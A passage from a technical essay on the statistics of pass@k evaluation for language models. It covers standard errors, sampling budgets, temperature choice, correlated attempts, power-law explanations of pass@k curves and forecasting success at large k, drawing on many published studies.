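A benchmark's score varies for two reasons. Another set of problems would have been easier or harder, and another set of attempts at the same problems would have gone differently. To separate them, let h be a problem's true pass@k and μ the average of h over all problems of that kind. Then

estimate = μ + (h - μ) + (estimate - h)

The last term is sampling noise. Because the estimator is unbiased, this noise averages to zero whatever h is, so it is uncorrelated with h - μ and the two variances add up. Averaging over m independently chosen problems divides both by m:

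variance of the benchmark's score = (variance of h between problems + average noise variance) / m

For pass@1, the average noise variance is the average of p(1 - p) across problems, divided by n, where p is a problem's success rate and n is the number of attempts per problem. Increasing n reduces only this noise, while adding problems also reduces the variance that comes from the choice of problems.

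Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with 20 simulated tasks whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 20 attempts per task, the standard error of the average is 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as if they came from 400 separate tasks gives 0.025, about a third of the correct value. With more attempts per task, the incorrect figure keeps falling, but the true standard error levels off.

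Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 attempts, and that problems with p = 0.5, 0.05 and 0.001 are equally common.

| Problems | Attempts per problem | Standard error of pass@1 | Standard error of pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.012 | no estimate |
| 100 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.033 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.072 | 0.131 |

For a claim about problems of this kind in general, the best plan here is to use as many problems as possible and make only k attempts at each. If the claim is instead about one fixed benchmark, such as a model's pass@10 on HumanEval, the differences between problems are part of the quantity being measured and the number of problems, m, can't grow, so only more attempts reduce the error. Evaluators should therefore say which kind of claim their error bars support. Writing good new problems also costs far more than running attempts. Milletarì and Kundu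 add that extra attempts can't correct an unrepresentative selection of problems.

For the general claim, the standard error can be calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the m per-problem estimates by the square root of m. This covers both sources of variation without a formula for the noise. Turning it into a confidence interval takes more care on small benchmarks. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns against the popular bootstrap, which resamples the recorded results to see how much the score varies. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

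### How many attempts to draw

In *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend two to four times k attempts per problem. They were comparing ways of sampling from diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of an answer in any order. To check that sampling noise wasn't producing their results, they calculated the largest possible 95% margin of error on each benchmark, whatever the success probability. The table adds the margins for n = k, and the 2k margin for the AIME, calculated the same way.

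| Benchmark | Problems | n = k | n = 2k | n = 4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 974 | ±3.1 points | ±2.0 | ±1.4 |
| MATH500 | 500 | ±4.4 | ±2.9 | ±1.9 |
| HumanEval | 164 | ±7.7 | ±5.0 | ±3.4 |
| AIME (one year) | 30 | ±17.9 | about ±12 | ±7.9 |

These margins cover sampling noise on a fixed benchmark, so the advice doesn't conflict with spreading a budget over more problems. Doubling n from k to 2k cuts the margin by about a third. *QuestA* also uses at least 2k attempts, and Chen and colleagues drew 200, twice their largest k.

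On the AIME, even 4k attempts leave a lot of room for chance. Three of the sampling methods that Fang and colleagues tested on the 2024 problems had pass@32 scores of 29.6%, 31.0% and 32.3%, well within the worst-case margin of each other. They point out that the actual noise is smaller, because a model has almost no chance on many AIME problems and a problem that never gets solved adds no noise. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish an order among those three methods. (A comparison on the same problems can use paired tests, which a later section covers.)

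Average accuracy on the AIME is noisy too. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) drew 512 attempts per problem from a small reasoning model and repeatedly resampled smaller sets from them. Averages over 16 attempts per problem varied by several percentage points. The paper recommends at least 64 attempts and uses 128 for its own results.

### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k when the aim is to rank models. They begin with a uniform prior, meaning that every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the first attempt. After c successes in n attempts, the average of the plausible values is

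q = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

A model's score is the average of q over the problems, and the variance of that score is the sum of q(1 - q)/(n + 3) over the problems, divided by m². For Cooling Tower, q is 4/12, or 0.33. The estimate for a problem with no successes now has some uncertainty, which fixes the zero error bars described above. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' credible intervals (the ranges that probably contain their true scores) overlap. The method also handles graded answers, such as partly correct ones.

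They tested the Bayesian ranking on 11 models and four sets of competition math problems, with 80 attempts per problem, and counted how many attempts it took for the ranking to settle. On problems from the Harvard-MIT tournament, the Bayesian ranking took 44 attempts on average and the best version of pass@k took about 70. On problems from Brown University's olympiad, the Bayesian ranking took 27 and pass@k took 49. On the 2025 AIME, 80 attempts weren't reliably enough even for the Bayesian ranking. Any method needs many attempts to rank models with similar success rates. In a simulation with 30 problems and two models whose average success probabilities were 0.608 and 0.621, 80 attempts per problem put them in the right order 84% of the time, and getting to about 95% took roughly 200.

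However, the method's score estimates the average success probability, which is pass@1, rather than pass@k. With the uniform prior, it ranks models exactly as the plain average does, because q increases linearly with c. The faster convergence is therefore an advantage of pass@1 over pass@k, and the Bayesian part contributes the intervals. The test also favours pass@1 by design, because it defines the correct ranking as the one given by average accuracy over all 80 attempts. If one model is better with one attempt and another with eight, pass@8 should rank them differently from pass@1, but that would be scored as an error in this test.

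A uniform prior would also give poor estimates of pass@k itself. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, it implies an expected pass@10 of 10/31, or 0.32, while the true value for the hard problem on the three-problem benchmark is 0.01. Hariri and colleagues allow other priors, such as results from an older version of the same model. In their simulations, a little of this older data improved the early rankings, but too much of it made later rankings worse.

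One reason they give for abandoning pass@k is that its variance has no closed-form expression, but Milletarì and Kundu have since derived one.

### Settings that belong to the score

A pass@k score depends on the model, the prompt, the temperature, the token limit, the rule for extracting the answer and the verifier. Smaller details also affect it. For HumanEval, Chen and colleagues stopped each attempt when the model began a new function or class. They also used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Reproducing or extending a curve requires all of these settings.

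The best sampling temperature can depend on k. Chen and colleagues found that a Codex model with 679 million parameters did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They explained that higher temperatures make the attempts more diverse. When they plotted both scores against model size, they used the best temperature for each, so the two curves describe the same models under different settings.

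Diversity does not fully explain why the best sampling temperature can rise with k. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, starts from an observation in earlier work that the best temperature for a single problem is the same at every k. With independent attempts, pass@k is 1 - (1 - p)^k, which always rises with p, so the temperature that gives the highest p also gives the highest pass@k. The best temperature for a benchmark can therefore change with k only if the best temperature differs between problems. A small change in p changes a problem's pass@k by k(1 - p)^(k - 1) times as much, and as k grows, this factor becomes negligible for easy problems long before it does for hard ones. If hard problems benefit from a higher temperature, the benchmark's best temperature rises with k.

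Jeong gives an example with equal numbers of easy and hard problems. As the temperature t goes from 0 to 1, the success probability falls from 0.60 to 0.30 on easy problems and rises from 0.25 to 0.40 on hard ones. The best t is 0 for k = 1, 0.54 for k = 5 and 0.67 for k = 10. In another example, most problems are hard and benefit strongly from a higher temperature, and the best t falls from 1 at k = 1 to 0.72 at k = 3. Whether the best t rises with k, as Chen and colleagues saw, therefore depends on the model and benchmark. Jeong's paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how common the rise is.

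In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four more recent models, typically with 1,500 attempts per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The best single temperatures on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, were as follows.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
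| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The old pattern appears clearly in Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B, where most of the change happens between k = 1 and k = 16. It does not appear in the other two models. Orly and colleagues chose each temperature on the same problems they used to score it, so differences of 0.1 may be due to chance. It is safest to tune the temperature separately for each k that matters, on problems outside the benchmark, because a curve measured at a single temperature may understate what the model can do at small or large k.

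### When attempts are not independent

The estimator and its error bars assume independent attempts with the same p. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of single attempts. Ten independent attempts then have a 65% chance of at least one success. If the model instead uses one plan for all ten attempts, and the plan alone decides the result, the chance stays at 10%. If it writes ten different plans, exactly one of which works, the chance is 100%. Pass@1 is 10% in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them.

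Some planned diversity keeps the attempts independent but gives them different success probabilities, for example by using a different prompt, temperature or model for each one. The chance of at least one success is then 1 minus the product of the separate failure probabilities. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), a comparison of debugging tools for coding agents, gives an unbiased estimator for a team of k different agents that each make one attempt. The evaluator runs each agent n times and computes

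1 - product of (n - c_j)/n, for j from 1 to k

where c_j is the number of successes by agent j. Simple success rates cause no bias here, because each agent's rate enters the product only once and the agents' runs are independent. If an agent makes several attempts, its factor becomes the ratio C(n - c, k)/C(n, k), with that agent's own n, c and k.

Pooling all the runs and using the ordinary estimator estimates the chance of success when each attempt uses a randomly chosen prompt, rather than when each prompt gets one attempt. Suppose that a model solves a problem half the time with one prompt and never with another. One attempt with each prompt gives a 50% chance of success, while two attempts, each with a randomly chosen prompt, give a 44% chance. With many runs, the pooled estimate approaches 44%.

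Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, argue that mixing temperatures lets a model solve more problems. They drew 1,024 attempts per problem at each of twelve temperatures from four Qwen3 models. Across five benchmarks, the combined attempts solved 7.3 percentage points more problems than those at a single temperature, but there were twelve times as many of them. To control for this, they drew 13,312 attempts per problem at one temperature from Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME. After GPT-5 checked the reasoning and rejected lucky guesses, the extra attempts had solved no more problems than the first 1,024, while mixing temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems.

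That check covers one model and 30 problems, and some problems may appear to do better at one temperature only by chance. On one problem, the model succeeded in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the true success probability were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts would still fail about 14% of the time. Orly and colleagues, who had more data per problem, calculated the ideal mix of temperatures for each k. This mix was about 10% better than any fixed temperature at some values of k, but most of that advantage disappeared once they tuned a single temperature to each k.

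Feedback between attempts is a more serious problem because each attempt then depends on the earlier ones, so groups picked from different points in the sequence no longer resemble a fresh set of k attempts. The evaluator should instead run the whole sequence several times from the beginning and report the share of sequences that have succeeded by attempt k. Recording when each sequence first succeeded also gives the estimate for every smaller k. This method takes more attempts to reach the same precision. Twenty sequences of ten attempts use 200 attempts per problem, and if about half of the sequences succeed, the standard error is 0.11. With 200 independent attempts at a problem whose pass@10 is also one half, the ordinary estimator's standard error would be about 0.09.

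## Why the curve over k bends as it does

A pass@k curve depends only on each problem's success probability, so its shape reflects how difficulty is spread across the benchmark. Researchers worked out this connection after experiments in 2024 produced similar curves for very different models and tasks.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Besides the agent sessions on SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 attempts per problem on four other benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (harder ones), MiniF2F-MATH (MATH problems restated in Lean) and CodeContests (programming contests). They used between 128 and 140 problems from each. They tested two Llama 3 models on all four benchmarks. On MATH and CodeContests they also tested a third Llama 3 model, two Gemma models and eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All of these models are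 weak by current standards.

| Model | Benchmark | Coverage with few attempts | Coverage with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% (k = 1) | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (k = 1) | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (k = 100) | 98.4% |
| All Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% (k = 1) | 0% |

Coverage rose everywhere except for Pythia on CodeContests, perhaps because Pythia's training text contained less code. On GSM8K and MATH only the final answer counted, so some of the late successes may have been lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and found valid reasoning in more than 90% of them, including most of those on problems the model rarely solved. They didn't check Pythia-160M, a far weaker model, so its 57% coverage is less trustworthy.

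For the Llama 3 and Gemma models, coverage plotted against the logarithm of k rose in nearly a straight line over several orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore added roughly the same number of percentage points. Such a line has to bend eventually, because coverage can't exceed 100%, and over a wide enough range the curves look like a stretched S. Brown and colleagues fitted them with an exponentiated power law:

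pass@k ≈ exp(-s k^(-r))

Here s and r are positive numbers chosen to fit the data. The formula makes -log(pass@k) a power law in k. At k = 1 it gives exp(-s), and a larger r makes the curve rise faster. The form comes from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which used it to relate pass rates on coding problems to training compute.

The formula also produces the near-straight stretch. The curve is steepest at about 37% coverage, where each tenfold increase in k adds about 85r percentage points. Between roughly 17% and 61% coverage, the slope is at least 80% of that maximum. With r = 0.28, this stretch covers a hundredfold range of k, which is long enough to look straight on a chart.

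Most measured curves followed the formula fairly well. The most obvious exception was Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH. Brown and colleagues say their fits are less exact than those relating a model's loss to its training compute. The last two columns below are derived from fitted values that Schaeffer and colleagues later published for Pythia on MATH.

| Model | s | r | Fitted pass@1 | Fitted pass@10,000 |
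|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8.026 | 0.194 | 0.03% | 26% |
| Pythia-160M | 6.591 | 0.280 | 0.14% | 61% |
| Pythia-1B | 5.452 | 0.315 | 0.43% | 74% |
| Pythia-12B | 4.113 | 0.370 | 1.6% | 87% |

For Pythia-160M, the fitted pass@1 is about half of the measured 0.27%, and the fitted pass@10,000 is four points above the measured 57%. The pass@1 error is hardly visible on a chart of coverage from 0 to 100%, but a forecast of small pass rates would be off by a factor of two.

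### Curves within one model family

Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family, tested on the same task, gave S-curves with about the same slope but different horizontal positions. When they slid the curves sideways so that they all passed through the same starting point, the curves nearly overlapped. On a logarithmic axis, sliding a curve sideways means multiplying k by a constant. If the overlap were exact, a smaller model would need the same multiple of a larger model's attempts at every level of coverage.

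The fitted values for Pythia suggest that the overlap is only approximate. A pure sideways shift would change s but not r, yet r nearly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. According to the fits, Pythia-160M needs about 9 times as many attempts as Pythia-12B to reach 10% coverage and about 25 times as many to reach 50%. A multiple measured at low coverage would therefore underestimate how many attempts the small model needs at high coverage.

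### The puzzle

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of failing all k attempts is (1 - p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Schaeffer and colleagues asked how the average of such failure rates across problems could fall as slowly as a power law. Using data from Brown and colleagues, they plotted the Pythia models' failure rates on individual MATH problems and found that each fell exponentially, though the average did not. Safety tests that repeat an attack on a model many times show similar curves.

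The plots of individual problems are weaker evidence of exponential decay than they appear. Schaeffer and colleagues computed each one with the usual estimator, which uses only the number of successes, c, among n attempts. When k is much smaller than n, this estimator gives a failure rate of almost exactly (1 - c/n)^k, whatever order the successes came in, so the plots would have looked exponential even if attempts had influenced one another. A better reason to expect exponential decay is that Brown and colleagues sampled each attempt separately under the same settings.

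The explanation has to lie in the averaging. Let f(p) be the density of the difficulty distribution, so that f(p) dp is the share of problems with a success probability between p and p + dp. Then

failure rate at k = ∫ (1 - p)^k f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

When p is small, (1 - p)^k is close to e^(-pk). The chance that a problem remains unsolved after k attempts is therefore about 0.005% if p = 10/k, 37% if p = 1/k, and 90% if p = 0.1/k. So the failure rate at k is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. This is why the hard problem accounts for nearly all of the failure rate after 1000 attempts on the three-problem benchmark.

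Each tenfold increase in k lowers the threshold 1/k by a factor of ten. The failure rate follows a power law if the share of problems below the threshold shrinks by the same factor every time. That happens when the density of success probabilities p near zero is C p^(a - 1), where C is a positive constant and a, also positive, is the tail exponent. The share of problems with a success probability below a small value x is then (C/a) x^a, so making ten times as many attempts divides the failure rate by about 10^a.

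Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation of the constant as well. They replace p with z/k, which turns the integral into

C k^(-a) ∫ e^(-z) z^(a - 1) dz = C Γ(a) k^(-a), for z from 0 to infinity

The remaining integral no longer contains k. It is the gamma function Γ(a), which equals 1 for a = 1 and about 1.77 for a = 0.5.

### The theorem in both directions

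Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power-law tail in the difficulty distribution produces a power law in k, and that nothing else does.

Suppose that for small p the density equals C p^(a - 1) plus terms that are smaller by some power of p. Then the failure rate approaches C Γ(a) k^(-a) as k grows. The rest of the distribution doesn't affect the exponent, because the failure rates of easier problems fall exponentially and soon become negligible.

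Conversely, if the failure rate approaches A k^(-a) for some constant A, then the density near zero must approach (A/Γ(a)) p^(a - 1). This direction requires that no share of the problems has p exactly zero and that the density does not oscillate wildly near zero. The paper requires the density to be continuous down to zero, which is too strict because the density goes to infinity there when a is below 1. A density that only rises or only falls near zero is enough. Even without that condition, Karamata's Tauberian theorem shows that the share of problems with success probability below a small x is about A x^a / Γ(a + 1).

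Both directions describe the limit of large k, without giving a threshold for k. They also assume a continuous distribution, whereas a real benchmark has a finite number of problems and therefore a hardest solvable one. Once k is well beyond 1/p for that problem, the failure rate falls exponentially or levels off at the share of unsolvable problems, so a power law can hold only over a limited range of k.

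### Two examples with the same pass@1

If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their density is 1 everywhere, so a = 1 and the integral of (1 - p)^k is exactly 1/(k + 1). Any density that is continuous and positive at p = 0 gives the same exponent, though with a different constant.

In the second example, the difficulty distribution is Beta(0.5, 0.5). Its density, 1/(π√(p(1 - p))), is high at both ends and lowest in the middle, so the model solves many problems on nearly every attempt and many others on almost none. Near p = 0, the density is about p^(-0.5)/π, so a = 0.5, C = 1/π, and the failure rate is about 1/√(πk).

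The average success probability is 0.5 in both examples. The table compares them with a benchmark on which every problem has p = 0.5.

| Failure rate | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every p = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.001 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.176 | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.0056 |

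If per-problem success rates follow a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution instead of a uniform one, pass@1 is the same, but 56 times as many problems remain unsolved at k = 10,000. Halving the failure rate takes twice as many attempts under the uniform distribution and four times as many under Beta(0.5, 0.5).

For any Beta(a, b) distribution of per-problem success rates, the failure rate approaches (Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)) k^(-a) as k grows. The tail exponent is a, and b affects only the constant.

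The benchmark's size limits the range of k over which the power law holds. If 128 problems came from Beta(0.5, 0.5), the hardest would typically have a success probability of about 0.00015. The power law would last until k is around 7,000, by which point the expected number of unsolved problems has dropped below one. As a rule of thumb, a measured curve provides little evidence about the power law once only one or two problems remain unsolved.

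Real difficulty distributions can have this U shape. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) measured the share of successful attempts per problem while training two models on competitive programming. For both models, the share was close to 0 or 1 on most problems. But each share came from a limited group of attempts, so a share of 0 could mean that p is zero or merely small. The data therefore show the U shape more clearly than the exact form of the density near zero, which determines the exponent.

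### What an exponent below 1 costs

A problem with success probability p takes 1/p attempts on average to solve. If the difficulty distribution has a tail exponent of 1 or less, the average over problems is infinite, because the rare problems with tiny p contribute too much. On a finite benchmark of solvable problems, the average is finite, but the hardest problems account for most of it. The three-problem benchmark takes 341 attempts per problem on average, and 98% of all attempts go to the hard problem.

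Meir and colleagues showed that when a is below 1, someone who works through a large pool of problems, trying each one until it is solved, will solve a number that grows only as the a-th power of the total number of attempts. For a = 0.35, ten times as many attempts solve about 2.2 times as many problems, since most of the additional attempts go into a few very hard ones. Making one attempt at each unsolved problem in turn avoids getting stuck, and they proved this is the best schedule for independent attempts when nobody knows in advance which problems are hard.

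### Curves without a power law

If every problem's success probability p is at least some floor, the failure rate at k can't exceed (1 - floor)^k, which falls exponentially. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the failure rate is 0.091 at k = 10 and 0.0099 at k = 100. If p is spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, the rates are 0.054 and 0.00006. Someone who had seen only the first ten attempts could easily confuse the two curves.

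The failure rate can fall faster than any power of k even without a strict floor on p. Decugis and colleagues, adapting the proof of Schaeffer and colleagues, show that this happens if the density of p near zero is no larger than a constant times exp(-c/p^α), for some positive c and α. Such a benchmark can have problems with arbitrarily small p, but they become rare too quickly as p approaches zero to sustain a power law.

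Another of Schaeffer and colleagues' examples helps to explain the near-straight rise that Brown and colleagues saw. In this example the density is proportional to 1/p between a floor and a maximum, so the problems are spread evenly over the logarithm of p. There are as many between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. With a floor of 0.0001 and a maximum of 1, pass@k takes these values:

| k | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | 10,000 |
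|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 11% | 32% | 56% | 80% | 98% |

Each tenfold increase in k adds 21 to 24 percentage points to pass@k because it brings another equally large group of problems within reach. This continues until no harder problems remain, after which the failure rate falls exponentially with k. A straight line against log k therefore indicates that difficulty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over the range measured. It gives no information about the harder problems beyond that range, which determine how pass@k grows at larger k.

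Problems with p = 0 have the opposite effect and make the failure rate level off. If a share u of the problems is unsolvable, then

failure rate at k = u + (1 - u) × failure rate of the solvable problems

Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached such a plateau on GSM8K, where its coverage stopped at 127 of 128 problems, or 99.2%. The problem it failed in all 10,000 attempts was about a father's losses at a horse race. Brown and colleagues found that the answer key for this problem was wrong, so a correct solution could never match it.

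Showing that a problem is unsolvable is much harder when the answer key is right. On CodeContests, each Pythia model failed 1.4 million times in a row. That puts its average success probability below about 2 in a million, with 95% confidence, but doesn't show that the probability is zero.

A plateau can also look like a power law over a limited range of k. Suppose that 10% of the problems are unsolvable and the rest have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The failure rate falls from 0.182 at k = 10 to 0.109 at k = 100. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.22 and predicts 0.065 at k = 1000, but the true value is 0.101. On logarithmic axes, a failure curve that flattens suggests that some problems are unsolvable, while one that bends down suggests that every problem has at least some minimum success probability above zero. Either bend may begin only beyond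 the largest k measured.

Singh and Singh make the related objection that the theorem depends on the tail of a distribution that nobody observes directly. An evaluator sees only success counts, and after 10,000 failures the count is the same whether a problem has p = 0 or p = 0.000001. Fitting a difficulty distribution to the counts, which the next section covers, therefore requires assuming the shape of the tail.

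### Plotting the failure rate or -log(pass@k)

Brown and colleagues fitted a power law to -log(pass@k), while the derivation above concerns the failure rate. Writing F for the failure rate, pass@k is 1 - F, and

-log(1 - F) = F + F²/2 + F³/3 + ...

When F is small, the first term is nearly the whole sum. F and -log(pass@k) differ by about 0.5% at F = 0.01 and by about 5% at F = 0.1. But -log(pass@k) is 0.69 at F = 0.5 and 4.6 at F = 0.99. The theorem holds for both quantities because it concerns the limit in which pass@k approaches 1.

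Away from that limit, the choice between plotting -log(pass@k) and plotting the failure rate matters a great deal. For Pythia-160M, the fitted curve for -log(pass@k) has a constant exponent of 0.28. The model's failure rate starts at 0.997 and barely moves at first, since a model that solves almost nothing has a failure rate close to 1 whatever its exact pass rate. Even at k = 10,000, when the failure rate has fallen to 0.43, the failure rate's local exponent is only about 0.2. An exact power law on one plot therefore has to bend on the other.

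The r in the Pythia table therefore describes the curve over a range in which most of the models still failed on many problems, and doesn't measure the tail exponent. If the exponentiated power law continued to hold at much larger k, the exponent of the failure rate would eventually rise to r, but the data end well before that point.

Comparing published exponents therefore requires checking which quantity each fit used and how close pass@k came to 1. The smallest k in the fit also matters, because formulas derived for large k can be inaccurate at small k. Decugis and colleagues found that both power-law and exponential fits tended to overestimate pass@k at small k. They replaced k with k + k₀ in the exponentiated power law and fitted k₀ as a third parameter. In the uniform example, the exact failure rate is a power of k + 1 rather than k, which shows why such a shift may help.

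### Levi's model

Before Schaeffer and colleagues published their theorem, Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had proposed a more specific explanation. Levi imagines a model that has memorised the answer to every problem but sometimes fails to retrieve it, for instance because it makes a mistake in one of the steps. The chance of failure varies between problems and follows a beta distribution. In terms of success probabilities, the difficulty distribution is Beta(a, b), and

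pass@k = M × (1 - failure rate under Beta(a, b))

The factor M is the highest coverage the model can reach. Levi added it because real language models haven't memorised everything. It has the same effect as making a fraction 1 - M of the problems unsolvable.

Levi fitted this formula to several of the curves from Brown and colleagues. The typical tail exponent was about 0.35, with b between 2 and 20. At that exponent, halving the distance to the maximum takes about seven times as many attempts. The fitted distributions had average success probabilities between 2% and 15%, so most problems were hard for these models.

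Levi also defines an "inference loss", M minus pass@k, which falls as a power law. Because it measures the distance to the maximum, M, it goes to zero even when some problems are unsolvable. The failure rate, 1 minus pass@k, instead levels off at 1 - M. On a benchmark with M = 0.9, about 10% of the problems remain unsolved even when the inference loss is tiny.

Levi's approach differs from the later theorem mainly in assuming a beta distribution from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues need to assume only how the distribution behaves near zero, and they show that a power law in k implies this behaviour. But Levi's formula covers the whole curve, including small k and a plateau, where the theorem gives no prediction.

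Levi offers a second account in which all problems are equally hard but the attempts are correlated. If each attempt largely repeats earlier ones, k attempts are worth fewer than k independent ones. The effective number is

k_eff = 1 + 2^(-κ) + 3^(-κ) + ... + k^(-κ)

and the failure rate is q^(k_eff), where q is the chance that a single attempt fails. With κ = 0 the attempts are independent and the failure rate falls exponentially. With κ = 1, k_eff grows like the logarithm of k, which turns the exponential into a power law. For q = 0.7, its exponent is 0.36, close to Levi's typical value. With κ above 1, k_eff has an upper limit, and the curve levels off.

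Both accounts fit the coverage curves well, but we can choose between them using the success rates on individual problems. Brown and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a success rate above 75% on 84 of the 128 GSM8K problems, and of 10% or less on five. Problems of equal difficulty wouldn't produce such a spread over 10,000 separate attempts. Unequal difficulty is therefore the better explanation for this kind of data.

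Levi tested the correlated version on a small image model trained to reproduce 400 pictures of clothing. An attempt succeeded if the reproduction was close enough to the original. The formula approximated the measured pass@k curves well, and errors in different attempts were correlated. However, Levi calculated the correlations by multiplying the errors from two attempts and averaging the products over the pictures. A picture that is hard to reproduce has large errors in both attempts, which raises this average even if the attempts are independent. The experiment therefore can't distinguish correlated attempts from unequal difficulty either.

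### Where the hard problems come from

The theorem identifies the kind of difficulty distribution that produces a power law, but it doesn't explain why benchmarks should have such a distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to publish a curve that follows a neat law. If publication is selective in this way, some new benchmarks may not show a power law.

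The verifier can also make some problems harder. Of the 122 CodeContests problems that came with Python solutions, Brown and colleagues found 35 on which supposedly correct solutions failed the tests. Some of these problems have several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. A model then has to solve the problem and also happen to produce the expected output, which lowers p for reasons unrelated to programming skill.

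*DecompRL* (2026), a paper on training models to split programs into parts, interprets the exponentiated power law of Brown and colleagues. It measures a problem's difficulty as log(1/p) and treats the problem as solved once k reaches 1/p. The law then implies that difficulty follows a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. A problem can therefore be pictured as a set of hurdles, the highest of which determines how hard it is. The chances of clearing independent hurdles multiply, so their difficulties add up on this scale, and the picture works best when one hurdle is much higher than the others. Because the picture is derived from the fitted formula, it isn't separate evidence that problems work this way.

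*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives a power law in a simple, mathematically solvable regression model. Each test problem has its own noise level, and an attempt succeeds if its error is within a small tolerance. On very noisy problems, few attempts succeed. The precision, which is the inverse of the noise variance, follows a gamma distribution with shape β/2 across problems. The share of problems with precision below a small value t is then proportional to t^(β/2). Once training has made the systematic error negligible, the success probability is proportional to the square root of the precision. The share of problems with success probability below x is therefore proportional to x^β, and the failure rate falls as k^(-β). Random noise can thus produce a hard tail, but the power law comes from choosing a gamma distribution. If very noisy problems were rarer than that distribution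 implies, the failure rate would fall faster.

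## Forecasting success at many attempts from few

The standard estimator works for any k up to n, the number of attempts per problem. Reaching k = 10,000 on 128 problems takes 1.28 million attempts, and many evaluators can run only a few thousand. To estimate pass@k for k above n, they have to assume something about the problems the model has rarely or never solved, because those problems determine the failure rate at large k.

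One approach extends the measured curve as a straight line. Another estimates how difficulty varies across problems and calculates the curve from that. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticised the existing versions of both and proposed a replacement.

### Extending a straight line

The line fit has four steps.

1. Estimate pass@k for values of k from 1 to n with the standard estimator.
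2. Convert each estimate to -log(pass@k).
3. Plot the results against k on logarithmic axes and find the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the points (ordinary least squares).
4. Extend the line to the k of interest and convert back to pass@k.

The choice of quantity in step 2 matters a lot. Suppose that the difficulty distribution is Beta(0.5, 0.5) and the evaluator somehow knows pass@1 and pass@10 exactly. Straight lines through those two points give these forecasts:

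| Quantity on the vertical axis | pass@100 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|
| -log(pass@k) | 0.947 | 0.985 |
| Failure rate | 0.938 | 0.978 |
| pass@k | 1.357 | 2.236 |
| True value | 0.944 | 0.982 |

Plotting -log(pass@k) or the failure rate works well here. Plotting pass@k itself gives impossible values, because nothing stops a rising line at 1.

Kazdan and colleagues report that line fits often forecast pass rates above 1, which they cap at 1 before measuring the error. But the formula they give for the line fit models pass@k itself as a power law. Brown and colleagues instead modeled -log(pass@k) as a power law, which keeps every forecast between 0 and 1. A poor result for the first version therefore doesn't show that the second would do as badly.

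Every version of the fit also uses least squares, which assumes that the points have independent errors, but all the points come from the same attempts. For a single problem, the number of successes, c, fixes the estimate at every k, so a hundred points contain no more information than c alone. The fit therefore looks much more certain than it is.

Least squares also gives every point the same weight, although some are much noisier than others. For a problem with p = 0.05 and ten attempts, the standard error is 0.07 at k = 1 and 0.49 at k = 10. Taking logarithms changes these errors but doesn't make them equal. If an evaluator plots every k from 1 to 100, 90 of the points lie above k = 10, so the right-hand half of the chart dominates the fit.

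A more serious problem is that the early part of the curve may have a different slope from the rest. Kazdan and colleagues describe a failure rate made up of two power laws, a large one that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly. For example, take

failure rate at k = 0.45/k + 0.05/k^0.25

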